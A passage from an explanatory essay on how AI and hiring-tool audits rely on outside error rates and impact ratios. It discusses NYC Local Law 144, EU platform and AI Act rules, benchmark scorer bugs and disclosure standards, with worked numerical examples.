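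The two judgements have nearly halved the sample. If they are wrong, and a material error is certain to get past the company's checks, the auditor has a 19% chance of missing it instead of 5%. A wrong guess about the failure rate in a betting test only makes the test longer, but a wrong risk assessment weakens the audit's guarantee, because the guarantee assumes the assessment is right. An AI auditor takes the same kind of risk by testing a chatbot less because its vendor reports a strong safety filter.

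Financial auditors have some protection against this. International standards require them to gather evidence for their risk assessments and to do some direct testing of every material category in the accounts, however low they judge the risk.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most-selected group. The audit may use data on other employers' applicants, so an employer can rely on an outside impact ratio much as it could rely on an outside error rate, although the two are different measures.

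The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set the conditions in the DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). "Test data" means any data that does not come from employers' real use of the tool:

| Employer's situation | Audit using other employers' data | Audit using test data |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too little data for a statistically significant audit | Allowed if the employer gives the auditor its own data | Allowed |
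| Has used it and has enough data | Allowed if the employer gives the auditor its own data | Not allowed |

An audit that uses test data must explain why and describe how the auditor generated or obtained the data. But the DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, confirms that the city has set no standard for test data or statistical significance, so the auditor decides both.

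Pooled data can hide a problem at one employer even when that employer contributes its own records. Suppose other employers supply records of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and the tool selected 50% of the men and 48% of the women. One more employer adds records of 200 men and 200 women, and the tool selected 50% of those men and 25% of those women. The impact ratio for women is 0.50 at that employer but 0.94 in the pooled data. The rule does not require the auditor to publish a separate ratio for each employer.

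The pooled data can also cover different kinds of job. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. The researchers applied the US four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination, to each position separately. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to a position where the tool disadvantaged their group. The vendor's overall averages did not show this. For example, if applicant numbers are equal and a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of another for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs, the impact ratio is 0.67 for each kind of job but 1.0 overall.

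Averaging over the stages of hiring can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found no discrimination in the overall rate at which registered men and women were hired, but it found five disparities when it followed candidates through each stage.

The law does not require auditors to report sampling error, even for very small groups. In the DCWP's example audit, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

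The law also doesn't set a pass mark. An employer can keep using a tool after a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study in which only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.80. Employers with bad results may be less likely to publish them, so the 96% is a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

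New York City's AI hiring law was still in force in August 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the city's own compliance reviews were inaccurate.

### European rules on platforms and AI models

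The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The EU's 2024 regulation on those audits requires auditors to consider inherent, control and detection risk, so a platform audit, like a financial audit, can depend on judgments of risk.

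An auditor can test a platform's published error rate by checking whether the platform calculated it properly, or rely on it to estimate how much forbidden content the platform carries. An auditor who relies on the rate needs to know what it is a percentage of. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 980,000 are lawful, and the classifier removes 10,000, including 1,000 lawful ones. The error rate is 10% as a share of removals but about 0.1% as a share of lawful posts, and neither figure shows how many forbidden posts stayed up.

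The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. This information helps companies that deploy a system notice when their cases differ from the provider's, but it does not include the error rates on their own cases.

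For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, goes further in letting evidence about one model count for another. Developers who sign it agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability, apart from negligible differences. The comparison therefore depends on the quality of those benchmarks. For example, if a benchmark's scorer misses more of the new model's successes than of the earlier model's, the new model can appear no more capable even when it is more capable.

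Laws and official frameworks rarely specify which tests to use. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compares the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models with a voluntary US framework and a Chinese national standard. All three call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none requires a particular academic benchmark.

### What to disclose about an outside figure

AI evaluation reports disclose much less than researchers recommend. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues read 25 papers on AI evaluation and found that 23 made stating assumptions a central recommendation. But the 20 evaluation reports they scored averaged 0.56 out of 2 for assumptions, 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that it had no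 outside review and justifying why.

An audit card is a structured record of who did an audit, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. It also lists conditions that would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. A borrowed error rate needs a similar record of its own. For the main chatbot example, with invented details about the benchmark, it might look like this:

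| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The judge's vendor, in a benchmark that it paid for |
| Population | 4,000 English replies from other chatbots, half of them failures |
| Date | March 2026 |
| Version | Judge 2.1 in the benchmark, 2.3 in the audit |
| Threshold | A score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag in both |
| Uncertainty | t = 95% (94% to 96%) and f = 5% (4% to 6%), sampling error only |
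| Role in the verdict | Premise: with t at 95%, the chatbot fails if f is below about 3.3% |

The narrow interval for f does not include the true value of 2% because it describes the vendor's sample rather than the audited chatbot. The population and version entries should make a reader suspicious. If the report also gives the raw count of 744 flags in 10,000 outputs, a reader who later measures f as 2% can redo the calculation and see that the chatbot should have failed. Vendors can publish most of this record themselves.

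Even a complete record can't reveal a mistake in the measurement itself. Li, Fan and Zhuang audited five safety benchmarks by making small changes to the questions and checking whether two open models' scores moved as they should. They found several errors in their own software. In one test, the program could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong, so the model could not have scored above 44%. In a test of social stereotypes, the program marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a model's 99% score looked like near-perfect fairness when it meant nearly the opposite.

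They therefore propose a "due-diligence gate" of six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed:

1. The changes to the questions actually reach the program that scores the answers, and the program can read nearly all of the answers.
2. The model's original score is clearly better than guessing.
3. The effect of superficial changes, which serves as the denominator of the final ratio, is not close to zero.
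4. The uncertainty calculation keeps each original question together with its altered versions.
5. The report states whether a good model's answer should change or stay the same.
6. Every repair to the scoring software comes with a test that would have caught the original bug.

None of their ten results could pass, because they had not yet implemented the last two checks. The classification is still informative, since it listed three results as having an unvalidated scorer. One of those scorers recognised refusals with ten text patterns, and nobody had measured how many refusals it missed. An auditor who uses a refusal rate from such a test also inherits the scorer's unknown error rates. The gate was designed for one kind of benchmark audit and tried on one small set of results, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Li, Fan and Zhuang also want auditors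 to publish a log of the bugs they found, with the figures before and after each repair.

A published rate can be correct and still mislead if readers have nothing to compare it with. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. In this experiment, recommendations differed more often, in 53.8% of cases, between pairs of audits with complete labels but different random seeds. Without that second figure, the first would look like strong evidence that missing data makes such audits unreliable, when the audits were unstable even with complete labels.

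The comparison is not quite fair, because the reruns also drew new samples of data while the audits with hidden labels kept the same samples. Tomar calls this the main threat to the result. The simulation also measured each group's outcomes using complete labels, which a real auditor with missing data would not have.

New York's example audit left out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and reported an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. If just 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rates for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would be below 0.80. Readers can make this calculation because the law requires auditors to publish the number of unknowns, but it does not allow auditors to use inferred demographics for those people.

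Tomar's proposed disclosure standard has nine items, including the rerun baseline, the amount of missing data and the results for combined groups such as Black women. To meet it, an auditor needs only one rerun and data the institution already has.

### The cost of refusing outside evidence

Auditors who refused all outside figures would repeat a lot of work. If 50 companies use the same AI judge and each spends 25 hours of expert time on labels, the total is 1,250 hours, compared with 25 for one shared calibration. Some companies might respond by commissioning fewer audits. Under the FRC's guidance, auditors may weigh benefit against cost when judging whether they have enough evidence.

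An employer that has never used a hiring tool has no records of its own, so a strict ban on outside data would prevent it from getting the audit it needs to start using the tool. New York's exception for first-time users solves that problem. It is harder to defend letting an employer with years of records rely on a pooled ratio without publishing its own.

Small employers have a better case for pooling. If a tool selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.70, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.47. The employer can't tell whether the tool is heavily biased against women or favours them. The pooled ratio is far more precise, though it may not apply to this employer's jobs. Publishing both ratios would take almost no extra work, because the auditor already has the employer's records from the pooled audit.
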